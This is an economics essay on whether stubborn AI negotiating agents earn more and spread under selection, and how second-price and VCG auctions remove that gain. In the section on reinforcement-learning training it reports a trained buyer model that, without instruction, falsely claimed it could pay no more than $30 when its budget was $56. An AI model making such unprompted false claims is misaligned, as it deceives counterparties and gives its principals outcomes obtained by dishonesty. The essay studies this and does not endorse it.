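# Strategy-proof marketplaces and the payoff from stubborn AI agents

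## Why stubborn bargaining can pay and spread

Software now negotiates deals for people and firms, and increasingly the other side uses such software too. The programs run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user tells the program what to buy or sell and on what terms, and it exchanges messages and offers with the other side until they agree or one of them ends the talks. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use comparable products.

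Economists call the program the *agent* and the person or firm it acts for the *principal*. The agent succeeds to the extent that the principal gains. That gain depends on the principal's *reservation value*, which is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. Suppose a seller would part with a bicycle for $40 and a buyer would go up to $60. The *gains from trade* are $20. Any price between the two limits leaves both better off, and the price determines how they split the $20. Neither side knows the other's limit, so each has a reason to hide its own.

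The seller's agent can also bargain as if $50 were the least it could take. A buyer with a limit of $60 may then agree to pay more, but a buyer with a limit of $45 will leave, and a sale that would have benefited both sides is lost. *Stubbornness*, or toughness, is a lasting habit of bargaining as if the deal were worth less to one's principal than it is, and refusing terms the principal would gain from. It is a *disposition*, a settled way of turning the principal's true values into offers, bids and refusals.

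Stubborn agents will become a lasting feature of markets if they earn more for their principals than accommodating agents do, and if higher earnings make them more numerous. In that case, an obvious possible remedy is to change the market's rules, in particular to strategy-proof ones, under which no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

### How a way of bargaining spreads

*Selection* is any process by which dispositions that earn more become more common. Users may switch to agents that get better deals, developers may train a model on the value of the deals it closes, and people may copy a successful agent's prompt (its standing written instructions). If stubbornness earns more, these processes can spread it even if nobody involved wants it.

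Copying successful agents can greatly change how a population behaves, even when no individual agent learns. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents, all on the same Claude model and differing only in their prompts, and paid them to solve arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by one with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Where the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Where it charged for each unit of text the agent wrote and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell to 10%. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rule. In a control population with random removal and copying, accuracy drifted upward if anything, so the rewording does not explain the collapse. However, these agents never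 traded with one another, so the experiment does not show which dispositions selection favours in bargaining.

Imitation by users has a similar effect in simulation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modelled 512 users, each with an assistant instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy the model and instruction of peers who earned more. The assistants played three games in which private and common interest conflict. With groups of 64, between 9% and 19% of the population ended up with public-spirited instructions, and welfare was between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst possible total to the best. Groups of four did much better. In price negotiation, *EvoEmo* (2025) evolved emotional styles by recombining and mutating those with the highest rewards, and the evolved styles saved buyers more money.

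Off-the-shelf models start out as soft bargainers, so selection has room to make agents tougher. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that the agents, by default, made concessions and proposed deals that were likely to be accepted.

### Why toughness can pay

Toughness does not obviously pay. A seller who overvalues her goods will refuse some profitable sales. Even a clear-headed seller can bluff as much as is worthwhile, so sincerely overvaluing the goods seems to add only mistakes.

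*The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) studies bargainers whose toughness is visible to the opponent. A buyer who can see that the seller will hold out behaves differently, and the seller can gain more from this change than she loses in missed sales. Heifetz and Segev had human psychology in mind, above all the "endowment effect", people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. But their argument requires only a fixed disposition that the other side can see, which a prompt or a trained model can supply.

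*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004; journal version 2007) sets out the model in a form that can be calculated exactly. A seller values a good at s and a buyer values it at b. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each side knows only its own. A tough seller bargains as if her value were s + ε, and a tough buyer as if his were b − τ. Both sides know ε and τ.

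Four more symbols describe how the market works when nobody is tough. P is the probability that a randomly matched pair trades. U is the seller's expected profit per meeting, V is the buyer's, and G = U + V is the total. Now add toughness. A deal is possible only where the two distorted ranges of values overlap, which is a stretch of length 1 − τ − ε. The model assumes that the bargaining rules work on this shorter stretch exactly as they did on the full one, only at a smaller scale. The seller's value falls within reach of a deal with probability 1 − τ − ε, and so does the buyer's, which brings the chance of trade down to P(1−τ−ε)². Profit per trade, as the seller sees it in the heat of bargaining, shrinks by the same factor again. But she undercounts. Each time she sells she gives up something worth s to her, not s + ε, so her true profit is higher by ε on every sale. Her true expected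 payoff is therefore

U(1−τ−ε)³ + P(1−τ−ε)²ε

and the buyer's is the same expression with V in place of U and the final ε replaced by τ.

The first term falls as ε grows, and the second at first rises. Starting from no toughness on either side, a small amount of ε costs the seller 3U per unit and brings in P. Toughness pays whenever U/P, her average profit per completed sale, is below one third. Heifetz and colleagues checked the corresponding condition for both sides together, G/P below two thirds, against bargaining games in the literature, and virtually every equilibrium they found satisfied it. If both sides choose their best toughness given the other's, the seller settles at

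ε* = (P − 3U) / (P + 3(P − G))

and the buyer at the same formula with V for U. Nobody has to calculate this. Heifetz and Segev prove that a population whose members meet at random drifts to these levels from a wide range of starting points, under any process in which dispositions that earn more become more common. Imitation of successful bargainers qualifies as well as biological inheritance does.

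### The sealed-bid double auction

The standard application is a rule that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer, and they trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. In the usual version, the price is halfway between the two (*The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, 1989).

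Even without toughness, both sides shade their offers. In the equilibrium that Heifetz and colleagues use, the seller asks ⅔s + ¼ and the buyer bids ⅔b + 1/12, where s and b are their true values for the good. A seller who places no value on the good asks for 0.25, and a buyer who values it at 1 offers 0.75. Because both sides misreport their values, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. The probability of trade is 9/32 and the expected gains are 9/64, or 0.141, split equally. If every mutually beneficial trade went through, the gains would be 1/6, or 0.167.

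Suppose the seller now becomes tough by 1/10 while the buyer stays as he was. Her ask rises by 0.075 at every value where a deal is still possible, and the buyer, who knows she is tougher, raises his bid by 0.025. She sells in 22.8% of meetings instead of 28.1%, but her average true profit on a sale rises from 0.25 to 0.325, so she earns more per meeting on average. She gains only because the buyer raises his bid. Her old ask was already the best reply to his old bids, so if he had not changed them, asking for more could only have lowered her profit.

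The payoff formula gives the expected true profit in each combination:

| | Buyer not tough | Buyer tough by 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller not tough | 0.070 each | seller 0.051, buyer 0.074 |
| Seller tough by 1/10 | seller 0.074, buyer 0.051 | 0.054 each |

The buyer and seller each earn more by being tough, whatever the other does. But when both are tough, each earns 0.054, compared with 0.070 when neither is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. Total gains fall by 23%, from 9/64 to 27/250, and the probability of trade falls from 9/32 to 9/50.

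Toughness settles at 1/10 because it is less rewarding against a tough opponent. With these numbers, a seller's best ε is (1 − τ)/9, where τ is the buyer's toughness. That is 1/9 against a soft buyer (τ = 0) and 1/10 against a buyer with τ = 1/10. Selection in this model therefore produces moderately stubborn bargainers who lose some deals, not ones who refuse every deal.

These figures depend on which equilibrium the bargainers play. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) finds uncountably many equilibria for the same auction, with efficiencies ranging from zero to the best that private information permits. The eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* give some support for using the straight-line bidding formulas, because the human subjects behaved roughly as those formulas predict.

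*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) examines the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse. If the proposer cannot directly observe that the responder is committed to refusing low offers, selection eliminates tough responders. In a two-stage game where both sides make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost the whole surplus. The gain from stubbornness therefore depends on the rules of the game and on what each side can see, so changing the rules might remove it.

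### Bargaining agents that learn or announce their toughness

Language models let people choose an agent's disposition. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a seller and a buyer with private information about demand bargained over a quantity and a payment. A deal lost value with every round of delay. The prompts told both agents how patient each side was, on a scale where 0.9 means that a deal keeps 90% of its value from one round to the next. A principal can therefore send out an agent that bargains as if delay reduced the deal's value less than it does. This overstated patience is closely related to ε, and the other side can see it, as it can see ε.

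For sellers whose true patience figure was 0.7, overstating it as 0.9 gave the best average result on seven of the nine models. Buyers with the same true figure had less to gain from overstating. As buyers, three models did best with overstatement, four with the truth and two with understatement. Liang and Xu varied one side at a time, so they measured each side's incentive to overstate but not the outcome when both sides do. They also did not test cases where the other side does not know the patience figure.

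Training can produce a tough bargainer without anyone specifying toughness. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model as a buyer. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, so buying at cost earned 1, while paying the whole budget or making no deal earned 0. The model initially opened close to its budget, but within a dozen training steps its opening offers had fallen sharply. For several steps, sellers kept walking away and the reward stalled. The model then conceded a little, and deals recovered. Finally, it became aggressive again, but with enough persuasion to keep the seller talking.

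In one test purchase with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and then raised its offer to the full $56. The trained model opened at $10, claimed at $30 that it could go no higher, and got the item for that price. It could have offered $26 more, and nobody had instructed it to make the false claim.

The results resemble the seller's side of the double auction. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger seller than any it had trained against, the trained buyer closed 75% of its deals, while GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role closed 91%. The trained buyer's average reward was still more than twice as high, at 0.41 against 0.18, so a developer who selects on deal value would keep the model that loses more deals. The stall in mid-training also fits the prediction that extreme toughness does not last. But the seller in training never learned to resist, so the experiment covers only the half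 of the dilemma that favours a stubborn buyer. A test against sellers ordered to refuse nearly every offer hints at the other half, as the trained buyer's reward dropped to 0.12.

### Project Deal

At first sight, the best evidence from real goods and real owners counts against the idea that stubborn bargaining pays. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a week-long market that the company, which makes Claude, ran among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system with no human involvement. In the main run they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls.

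Three more runs took place in parallel for comparison. In two of the four runs, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12.

Instructions to bargain hard had no such effect. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for those asking prices, the difference was around $1 and not statistically significant. These sellers did not sell significantly more or less often, and buyers who asked for an aggressive agent did not pay significantly less.

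This is weaker evidence against the toughness model than it looks. Naming an inflated asking price is one way of being stubborn, and the correction for asking prices removes its effect along with any real difference in what people owned, which leaves mostly the effect of tone. The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.78, which implies a standard error of about $2. That is compatible with a true saving of $3, which is more than the advantage of having the stronger model. The instructions were also private. The other agent saw only messages and had no proof that a hard bargainer would hold out, and the theory gives no reason to expect a gain from a commitment the opponent cannot see. Anthropic notes that its result does not fit well with earlier work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents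 perform.

The finding about model strength is limited too, because every agent in the market came from one company. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the more capable model also took the larger share within one OpenAI family, but Alibaba's highly capable flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' models.

A one-week market among colleagues can show which dispositions earned more in a single round, but not whether toughness would spread or die out, because nobody could change agents and try again. People with the weaker agent mostly failed to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for people with the stronger one. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred the results from Haiku, the weaker model. Users who cannot tell a good bargainer from a poor one will not reliably switch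 to the better one. Developers and large firms that log every price can tell the difference, so selection for tougher agents, if it comes, is likelier to start with them.

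## How a second-price auction removes the gain from misreporting

In the double auction, the seller gained from being tough because the buyer saw this and raised his bid. A rule that gave the buyer no reason to raise his bid would remove that gain. The second-price sealed-bid auction has this property whenever the other bidders bid truthfully, and it is simple enough to check by hand.

### What strategy-proofness requires

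A *mechanism* is a fixed rule that turns the participants' reports into an outcome and payments. In an auction, the reports are bids and the outcome is who gets the item. Write vᵢ for the true value of participant i, rᵢ for the report that i submits, and r₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else. Let uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ; vᵢ) be i's true gain, which is the worth of what i receives, measured by vᵢ, minus what i pays. The mechanism is *strategy-proof* if

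uᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ; vᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ; vᵢ)

for every participant i, every true value vᵢ, every alternative report rᵢ and every combination of reports r₋ᵢ. Game theorists call truthful reporting a *dominant strategy* in such a mechanism.

Strategy-proofness is a strong requirement because a truthful report must do at least as well as any other report, whatever rivals report. It need not do strictly better, and many misreports are harmless in a given case. The bidding formulas in the double auction did not meet this requirement. They were best replies only to each other, so a seller who expected a different sort of buyer would have wanted a different ask.

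### The auction and its proof

Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), found this rule while looking for a sealed-bid equivalent of the ordinary rising auction, where bidding stops at about the second-highest value. Stamp sellers had already used it as early as 1893, as Li notes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024).

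Suppose an agent bids for a principal who values the item at 60. Only the highest rival bid matters, because it determines whether the agent wins and what it pays if it does. The table gives the principal's true gain for three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 50 | Agent bids 60 (the truth) | Agent bids 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | wins, pays 40: gain 20 | wins, pays 40: gain 20 | wins, pays 40: gain 20 |
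| 55 | loses: 0 | wins, pays 55: gain 5 | wins, pays 55: gain 5 |
| 80 | loses: 0 | loses: 0 | wins, pays 80: loss of 20 |

For a bidder who values the item at 60, bidding 50 never lowers the price. It only loses them the item when the price would have been 55, which was worth paying. Bidding 100 wins them one extra auction, in which they pay 80 for an item worth 60 to them.

The general proof is similar. Let m be the highest rival bid and v the agent's true value. A bid above m wins and yields v − m, a bid below m loses and yields 0, and a bid equal to m yields one or the other, depending on how the auctioneer breaks the tie. So once the rivals have bid, the agent can get only v − m or 0. Bidding v wins when v is above m and loses when v is below m, so it always yields the larger of the two.

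Two bids can lead to different results only if the highest rival bid falls between them. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, uses this fact to show that a bidder who compares only neighbouring bids will not get stuck before reaching the best one. If bids are in whole dollars, moving any bid one dollar closer to the true value never lowers the bidder's gain, whatever the rivals do, and raises it for at least one rival bid.

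The rule also works when sellers compete for a contract. The lowest ask wins, and the winner receives the second-lowest ask. A seller with a true cost of 40 who asks for 50 gains nothing when the lowest rival ask is 70, since she receives 70 either way. When the lowest rival ask is 45, she loses a contract that would have earned her 5.

### A menu that one's own report cannot change

The same principle applies well beyond auctions. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) defines a participant's *menu* as the set of results she could get by changing her own report while the others' reports stay the same. In a second-price auction, the menu has two entries: no item and no payment, or the item at price m. Her rivals' bids determine m, and her own bid only selects one of the two entries.

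Gonczarowski and colleagues credit Hammond (1979) with the theorem that a mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if every participant always gets her favourite entry from her menu. The menu consists of everything she could get by submitting some report. If reporting truthfully is at least as good for her as any other report, it therefore gets her something at least as good as every entry on the menu. Conversely, if reporting truthfully always gets her her favourite entry, no misreport can get her anything better.

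*GemNet* (2024), a paper on designing auctions with deep learning, applies the idea to auctions of several items, where each menu entry is a bundle with a price. It also requires the menus to be compatible, so that no item is promised twice when all bidders take their favourite entries. The second-price rule meets this requirement. With truthful bids of 60, 55 and 40, the bidder at 60 faces a price of 55 and buys, while the other two face a price of 60 and decline. No bidder could influence a fixed price of 50 either, but two bidders would want the one item at that price.

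An auction can fail to be strategy-proof even when bidders cannot influence the price they would pay. Suppose the winner pays the third-highest bid, which her own bid still does not affect. If the item is worth 60 to the agent's principal and the two highest rival bids are 80 and 40, a bid of 60 loses, while a bid of 100 wins at a price of 40 and gains 20. The truthful bidder does not get her favourite entry, so she gains by exaggerating. Vickrey considered this variant and rejected it because bidders would bid above their values, by an amount that depended on what they expected of one another. Designers do make mistakes about this. Li recounts that Google wrongly claimed its format was strategy-proof when it began to sell advertising by auction.

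The designer also has little freedom in setting the menu price. Suppose the highest rival bid is 55 and the seller wants the item to go to whoever values it most. If the menu price were 50, a principal who values the item at 52 would want it, and a strategy-proof rule would have to give it to her although the rival values it more. If the price were 58, a principal who values the item at 57 would decline, and it would go to someone who values it less. Only a price of 55 avoids both errors. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, cite theorems by Green and Laffont and by Holmström that extend this result. Under weak assumptions, only one strategy-proof direct reporting rule always picks the most valuable allocation and charges losers nothing.

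That rule is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or *VCG mechanism*, which reduces to the second-price auction when there is one item for sale. Bidders report what each possible bundle is worth to them, the mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each bidder pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total reported value. For example, if a bidder wins two identical units and its rivals' best losing bids were 12 and 11, it pays 23. A bidder's gain equals its own true value for what it receives, plus the others' reported values for what they receive, minus a sum that depends only on the others' reports. When the bidder reports truthfully, the mechanism maximizes the sum of the first two terms, so a misreport can't increase the bidder's gain.

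### Rules under which one's own offer moves the price

In haggling, a trader's own offer affects the price. In the double auction, the price was halfway between the two offers, so every dollar a seller added to her ask earned her fifty cents more if the sale still went through.

The same temptation exists in the *first-price* auction, where the highest bidder pays its own bid. If the highest rival bid is 40, an agent with a value of 60 gains nothing by bidding 60, 10 by bidding 50 and 19 by bidding 41. But a lower bid is more likely to lose, and the best bid depends on how the others bid. Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for N bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a common maximum. Each bids (N − 1)/N of its value, so the agent with a value of 60 would bid 30 against one rival and 45 against three.

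These bids are right only if the rivals follow the same formula. If the agent learns that its single rival never bids above 20, it has no reason to bid much more than 20. A visible disposition can therefore change rivals' bids in a first-price auction, as it changes offers in haggling.

### From reports to dispositions

Selection acts on an agent's disposition, which the agent carries from one deal to the next. Strategy-proofness concerns single reports, but it takes only a short step to extend it to dispositions. A disposition in an auction is a map d from the principal's true value v to a bid d(v). The truthful disposition is d(v) = v, and a buyer's agent that is tough by 10 has d(v) = v − 10. Other dispositions might always bid 100, never bid above 50, or add a random amount. Success means the principal's true gain, as in the model of Heifetz and colleagues.

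Whatever the disposition, on any given occasion it produces some bid, and the proof above has already compared every bid with the truth. Hence

u(v, r₋ᵢ; v) ≥ u(d(v), r₋ᵢ; v)

for every value v and every set of rival bids r₋ᵢ. An inequality that holds in every single case also holds on average, for any mix of principals and any mix of rivals. *Against the same reports by others, no disposition earns the principal more than the truthful one.* This covers random dispositions and elaborate ones, and nobody has to know how likely the various rival bids are.

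The size of the loss depends on the rival bids. Suppose the highest of them is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, and the item is again worth 60. The truthful agent then gains 18 per auction on average. An agent that is tough by 10 gains 17.50, and one that is tough by 20 gains 16. An agent that always bids 100 gains 10. A slightly tough agent loses little because it misses only the purchases that would have gained the principal the least.

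In the double auction, the buyer's higher bid more than made up for such a small loss, but in a second-price auction, truthful rivals do nothing to offset it.

### Why truthful rivals do not give way

The argument depends on holding the other agents' reports fixed. The table shows what would happen if they varied. Suppose a rival would bid 80 against a truthful agent but only 40 against a stubborn one. The truthful agent bids its value of 60, loses and gains nothing. The stubborn agent bids 50, wins at a price of 40 and gains 20. Stubbornness would then be profitable even in a second-price auction, just as it is in haggling.

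Rivals who bid truthfully do not change their bids in response to a stubborn agent. Suppose a rival who values the item at 80 reads the agent's prompt and learns that the agent always bids 10 below its principal's value. Bidding 80 is still at least as good for the rival as any other bid. Even if the agent published its instructions and proved that nobody could alter them, a truthful rival would still bid 80. By contrast, the buyer in the double auction used this kind of information because his best bid depended on what the seller was likely to ask. Ausubel and Milgrom list as a merit of the VCG mechanism that bidders have no incentive to spend resources learning about their competitors' values or strategies.

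Against truthful rivals, then, a visible disposition earns exactly what a hidden one does, which is never more than the truth.

The rival must, however, know what the item is worth to it without anyone else's information, a condition economists call *private values*. This fits a firm buying supplies for its own use better than someone bidding for a painting to resell, who would like to know what the other bidders think it will fetch. When valuations depend on other bidders' information, generalised versions of the Vickrey auction can still make truthful reporting an equilibrium, but Chung and Ely point out that it is generally not a dominant strategy. The rival's best report may then depend on how it expects the others to behave, so a visible disposition can matter again.

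People also sometimes fail to bid truthfully when they should. Li describes an experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) in which each subject knew exactly what a virtual prize was worth to them and took part in 30 auctions in a row. Truthful bidding in the second-price format would make the price equal the second-highest value, but this happened in no more than 20% of auctions. Li's explanation is that bidders have to compare cases, as in the table, to see why the truth is best, and a bidder who loses track of the cases may think that a higher bid simply improves the odds of winning.

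Errors like these do not by themselves make stubbornness profitable. The inequality holds against mistaken bids as well as correct ones, provided the rivals would make the same mistakes whichever disposition they faced. Stubbornness can become profitable when rivals change their bids in response to it. Even a perfectly rational rival may do so, because truthful bidding is often not its only best reply. For example, a rival with a value of 55 that faces an agent known to bid 100 will lose whether it bids 55 or nothing, so it is no worse off giving way, and the auction has equilibria in which rivals do give way.

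## Whether selection then eliminates stubborn agents

Selection favours a stubborn agent only if it earns more than a truthful one. In a second-price auction with truthful rivals, a stubborn agent never earns more, but it may not disappear. If it earns less, selection works against it, at a speed that depends on how much less. If it earns the same, selection is neutral, and the agent's share of the population rises and falls by chance, which biologists call *drift*.

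Which of them applies depends on the rival bids the agent meets. Bidding 50 for an item worth 60, as in the earlier example, loses the principal money only when the highest rival bid falls between 50 and 60. If it never does, the agent earns the same profits as a truthful one. Game theorists say that bidding truthfully *weakly dominates* the lower bid, meaning that it is never worse and is better in at least one case. In a given market, that case may come up daily or not at all.

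### How little a small misreport costs

Suppose an agent faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent's principal values the item at v, but the agent bids v + δ. The extra δ changes the result only when the rival's bid lands between v and v + δ, which happens with probability δ if v + δ is below 1. The agent then buys at a loss between 0 and δ, averaging δ/2, so the expected loss is δ²/2. Underbidding by δ costs the same if v is at least δ, because the agent misses purchases that would have gained it δ/2 on average.

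A truthful agent earns v²/2 per auction, or 0.125 when its value v is 0.5. Misreporting by 0.1 reduces those earnings by 0.005, or 4%, while misreporting by 0.01 reduces them by only 0.04%. Selection therefore acts quickly against large misreports but has almost no effect on small ones.

Whoever selects among agents must also be able to detect the difference in their profits, but luck makes profits vary a great deal from one auction to the next. With a value of 0.5 and a misreport of 0.1, a user comparing the separate track records of two agents would need roughly 8,500 auctions from each before the gap reached twice its standard error. A developer who runs both agents against the same recorded rival bids would need about 50, because most of the luck then cancels out. Developers could therefore use tests to eliminate mildly stubborn agents that would survive selection by users' word of mouth.

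A stubborn agent loses a larger share of its profit when it faces more rivals. Suppose the agent's value also varies evenly between 0 and 1, and it always bids 0.1 too low (or zero, if its value is below 0.1). Against one truthful rival whose value varies the same way, it earns 2.8% less than a truthful agent would. Against nine such rivals, it earns 30% less. The loss is smaller in absolute terms with nine rivals, but a truthful agent's profit is also much smaller, and a large share of it comes from the narrow wins that the stubborn agent gives up.

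### When the costly cases die out

These calculations hold the rival bids fixed. Under selection the rivals change too, and the ones that made misreporting lower an agent's payoff may be the ones that disappear. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, proved that a stable outcome of selection can include weakly dominated strategies. *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* explains that the pressure against a weakly dominated strategy may vanish as some other strategies approach extinction.

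A stubborn disposition can survive selection in the ultimatum game, where one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to another. Refusing a low but positive offer is weakly dominated, because the responder gets nothing by refusing. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) simulated a population of proposers, each with a fixed offer out of a pie of 40, and a population of responders, each with a lowest acceptable offer. More profitable strategies grew at the expense of less profitable ones. Starting from an even mix of all strategies, the proposers settled on an offer of 9, whereas standard theory predicts 1. Enough responders refused less than 9 to make lower offers unprofitable. Once proposers stopped making those offers, the willingness to refuse them no longer reduced the responders' payoffs.

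To check whether this happened only because low offers had vanished completely, Gale and colleagues had a small share of each population adopt strategies at random, so that a few low offers continued. When the random share was the same on both sides, proposers settled on 7. When it was ten times larger among responders, they settled on 9 again, because random newcomers replenished the stubborn responders faster than the rare low offers eliminated them. When it was a hundred times larger among proposers, the offer fell to 1. Selection therefore eliminates stubborn responders only if they face low offers often enough.

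In *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Cabrales and Ponti (2000) found something similar in a mechanism that Sjöström designed to elicit the truth. In a three-person example, everyone reports the third person's preferences. Reporting them truthfully is weakly dominant for her, but her report affects her own payoff only when the other two disagree. If they both settle on the same false report, she gains nothing by reporting truthfully, and under imitation-like selection some populations end up in that state even though every report was in use at the start.

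The false outcome breaks down once the third person tells the truth more than three-sevenths of the time. A steady inflow of newcomers can stabilise it, but only if fewer than about 2.2% of the newcomers in the third person's role are truthful (the model assumes half are truthful in the other two roles). Cabrales and Ponti also show that truth-telling prevails from any mixed starting point if participants always move towards a best reply, however small the gain. The outcome therefore again depends on whether a developer optimises or users casually copy one another.

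Rivals in a second-price auction are free to give way. If they weren't, I would be tempted to say that less of this carries over to such an auction than it seems.

In the ultimatum game, low offers disappeared because proposers chose to stop making them. In a second-price auction, truthful bids vary with the principals' values, so as long as those values vary, some auctions will keep falling in the range where a misreport costs money. The auction also differs from Sjöström's mechanism, in which the other two people gain by matching the third person's report whether or not it is true, because every bidder in the auction has a dominant strategy.

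Results on auctions are therefore more favourable to truthful bidding, though with conditions. In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2021) let bidders in a second-price auction revise their bidding rules repeatedly. Bidders usually choose a best reply to what they expect the others to do, and they make errors that lose a lot of money no more often than errors that lose a little. As errors become rare, truthful bidding is among the patterns in which the bidders spend nearly all their time. Showing that it is the only such pattern requires further assumptions, including that nobody ever bids above their value. Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary selection against iteratively weakly dominated strategies*, give conditions under which imitation does remove weakly dominated strategies, and apply them to first-price auctions.

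All this assumes that people copy the strategies that earn more. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that a strategy that always earns less than another can survive if imitation also favours strategies for being common or for being rare. Users who pick an agent because everyone else has it could keep it in use even if it bids poorly.

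### When one bidder scares off the rest

Nax and Newton's ban on overbidding excludes an important case, in which one bidder intimidates the others. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (Blume and Heidhues, 2004) describes every equilibrium of the second-price auction with three or more bidders and independent private values. *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006) extends the result to several identical units. Besides the truthful equilibrium, there are many that involve such intimidation.

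For example, when values range from 0 to 100, one bidder may bid 60 whenever it values the item below 60, while the others bid zero whenever they value it below 60. Above 60, everyone bids truthfully. If the aggressive bidder's value is 20 and its rivals' values are 50 and 30, it wins and pays nothing. The rival with a value of 50 cannot gain by bidding 50, since it would still lose to the bid of 60. In the extreme case, one bidder always bids 100 or more and the rest always bid zero. Nobody would want to change their bid even after learning everyone's values.

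Drift could lead selection to favour an aggressive agent. Suppose an agent always bids 100, its rivals recognise it, and it meets one rival per auction, with each bidder's value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Against truthful rivals the agent always wins, but it pays 50 on average for something worth 50 on average, so it earns nothing on average. Against rivals that give up, it pays nothing and earns 50 on average. A truthful agent, to which nobody gives way, earns 16.7 on average, so the aggressive agent does better once more than a third of its rivals give up. Those rivals lose nothing by giving up, because they would have lost the auction anyway, so chance alone can raise their share above a third, after which selection favours the aggressive agent.

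This agent overstates what the item is worth to its principal, which is the opposite of stubbornness. Rivals that give up are understating what the item is worth to theirs, and the seller bears the loss.

The arrangement needs an aggressive bidder that the others can identify and count on to turn up. As Blume and colleagues point out, if that bidder is absent, those who bid zero would do better to bid their values. Such absences are common in an anonymous market with changing participants, and bidders that have learned to bid zero lose out each time.

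A reserve price, the minimum that a winner must pay, also breaks this equilibrium. With a reserve of 10, the aggressive bidder has no reason to bid when the item is worth less than 10 to its principal. Rivals that always give up then miss purchases they would have wanted, so they do better to bid, and their bids make overbidding risky. Blume and colleagues show that with three or more bidders, any positive reserve price leaves one equilibrium, in which everyone whose value exceeds the reserve bids it truthfully. But their result doesn't show how quickly bidders would reach that equilibrium. A reserve of 1 would keep the aggressive bidder out of only about one auction in a hundred, so its rivals would have little reason to start bidding again. A higher reserve gives them more reason to bid but leaves the item unsold more often.

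### Spite

Overbidding can also spread if selection rewards agents for earning more than their competitors. Suppose two bidders value an item at 50 and 40. With truthful bids, the winner pays 40 and gains 10. If the loser bids 49, the loser still pays nothing, but the winner gains only 1. The proof that truthful bidding is dominant does not rule out such overbidding, because it concerns only a bidder's own profit.

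The loser seldom knows the winner's value, so an agent that overbids out of spite risks winning at a loss. For small overbids, the agent's expected loss is small compared with the damage to the rival. If the agent's value is 0.5 and a truthful rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, overbidding by 0.1 costs the agent 0.005 on average, as before. It lowers the rival's expected profit from 0.125 to 0.08, a loss of 0.045, which is nine times the agent's own.

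The damage helps the agent spread only if it has few competitors. Schaffer showed in 1988 that selection in a small population can favour behaviour that lowers an individual's own payoff, provided it lowers the others' by more. In a population of N agents that meet in random pairs, the harm falls on one of N − 1 competitors, so it reduces their average profit by 0.045/(N − 1). That exceeds the agent's own cost of 0.005 only if N is below 10.

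Allowing for the fact that the others may overbid too, Schaffer's condition gives a resting point at which every agent bids

(Nv + 1)/(N + 1)

which is too much by (1 − v)/(N + 1). At a value of 0.5, the bid is 0.667 with two agents, 0.545 with ten and 0.505 with a hundred. In a large population, spite all but disappears.

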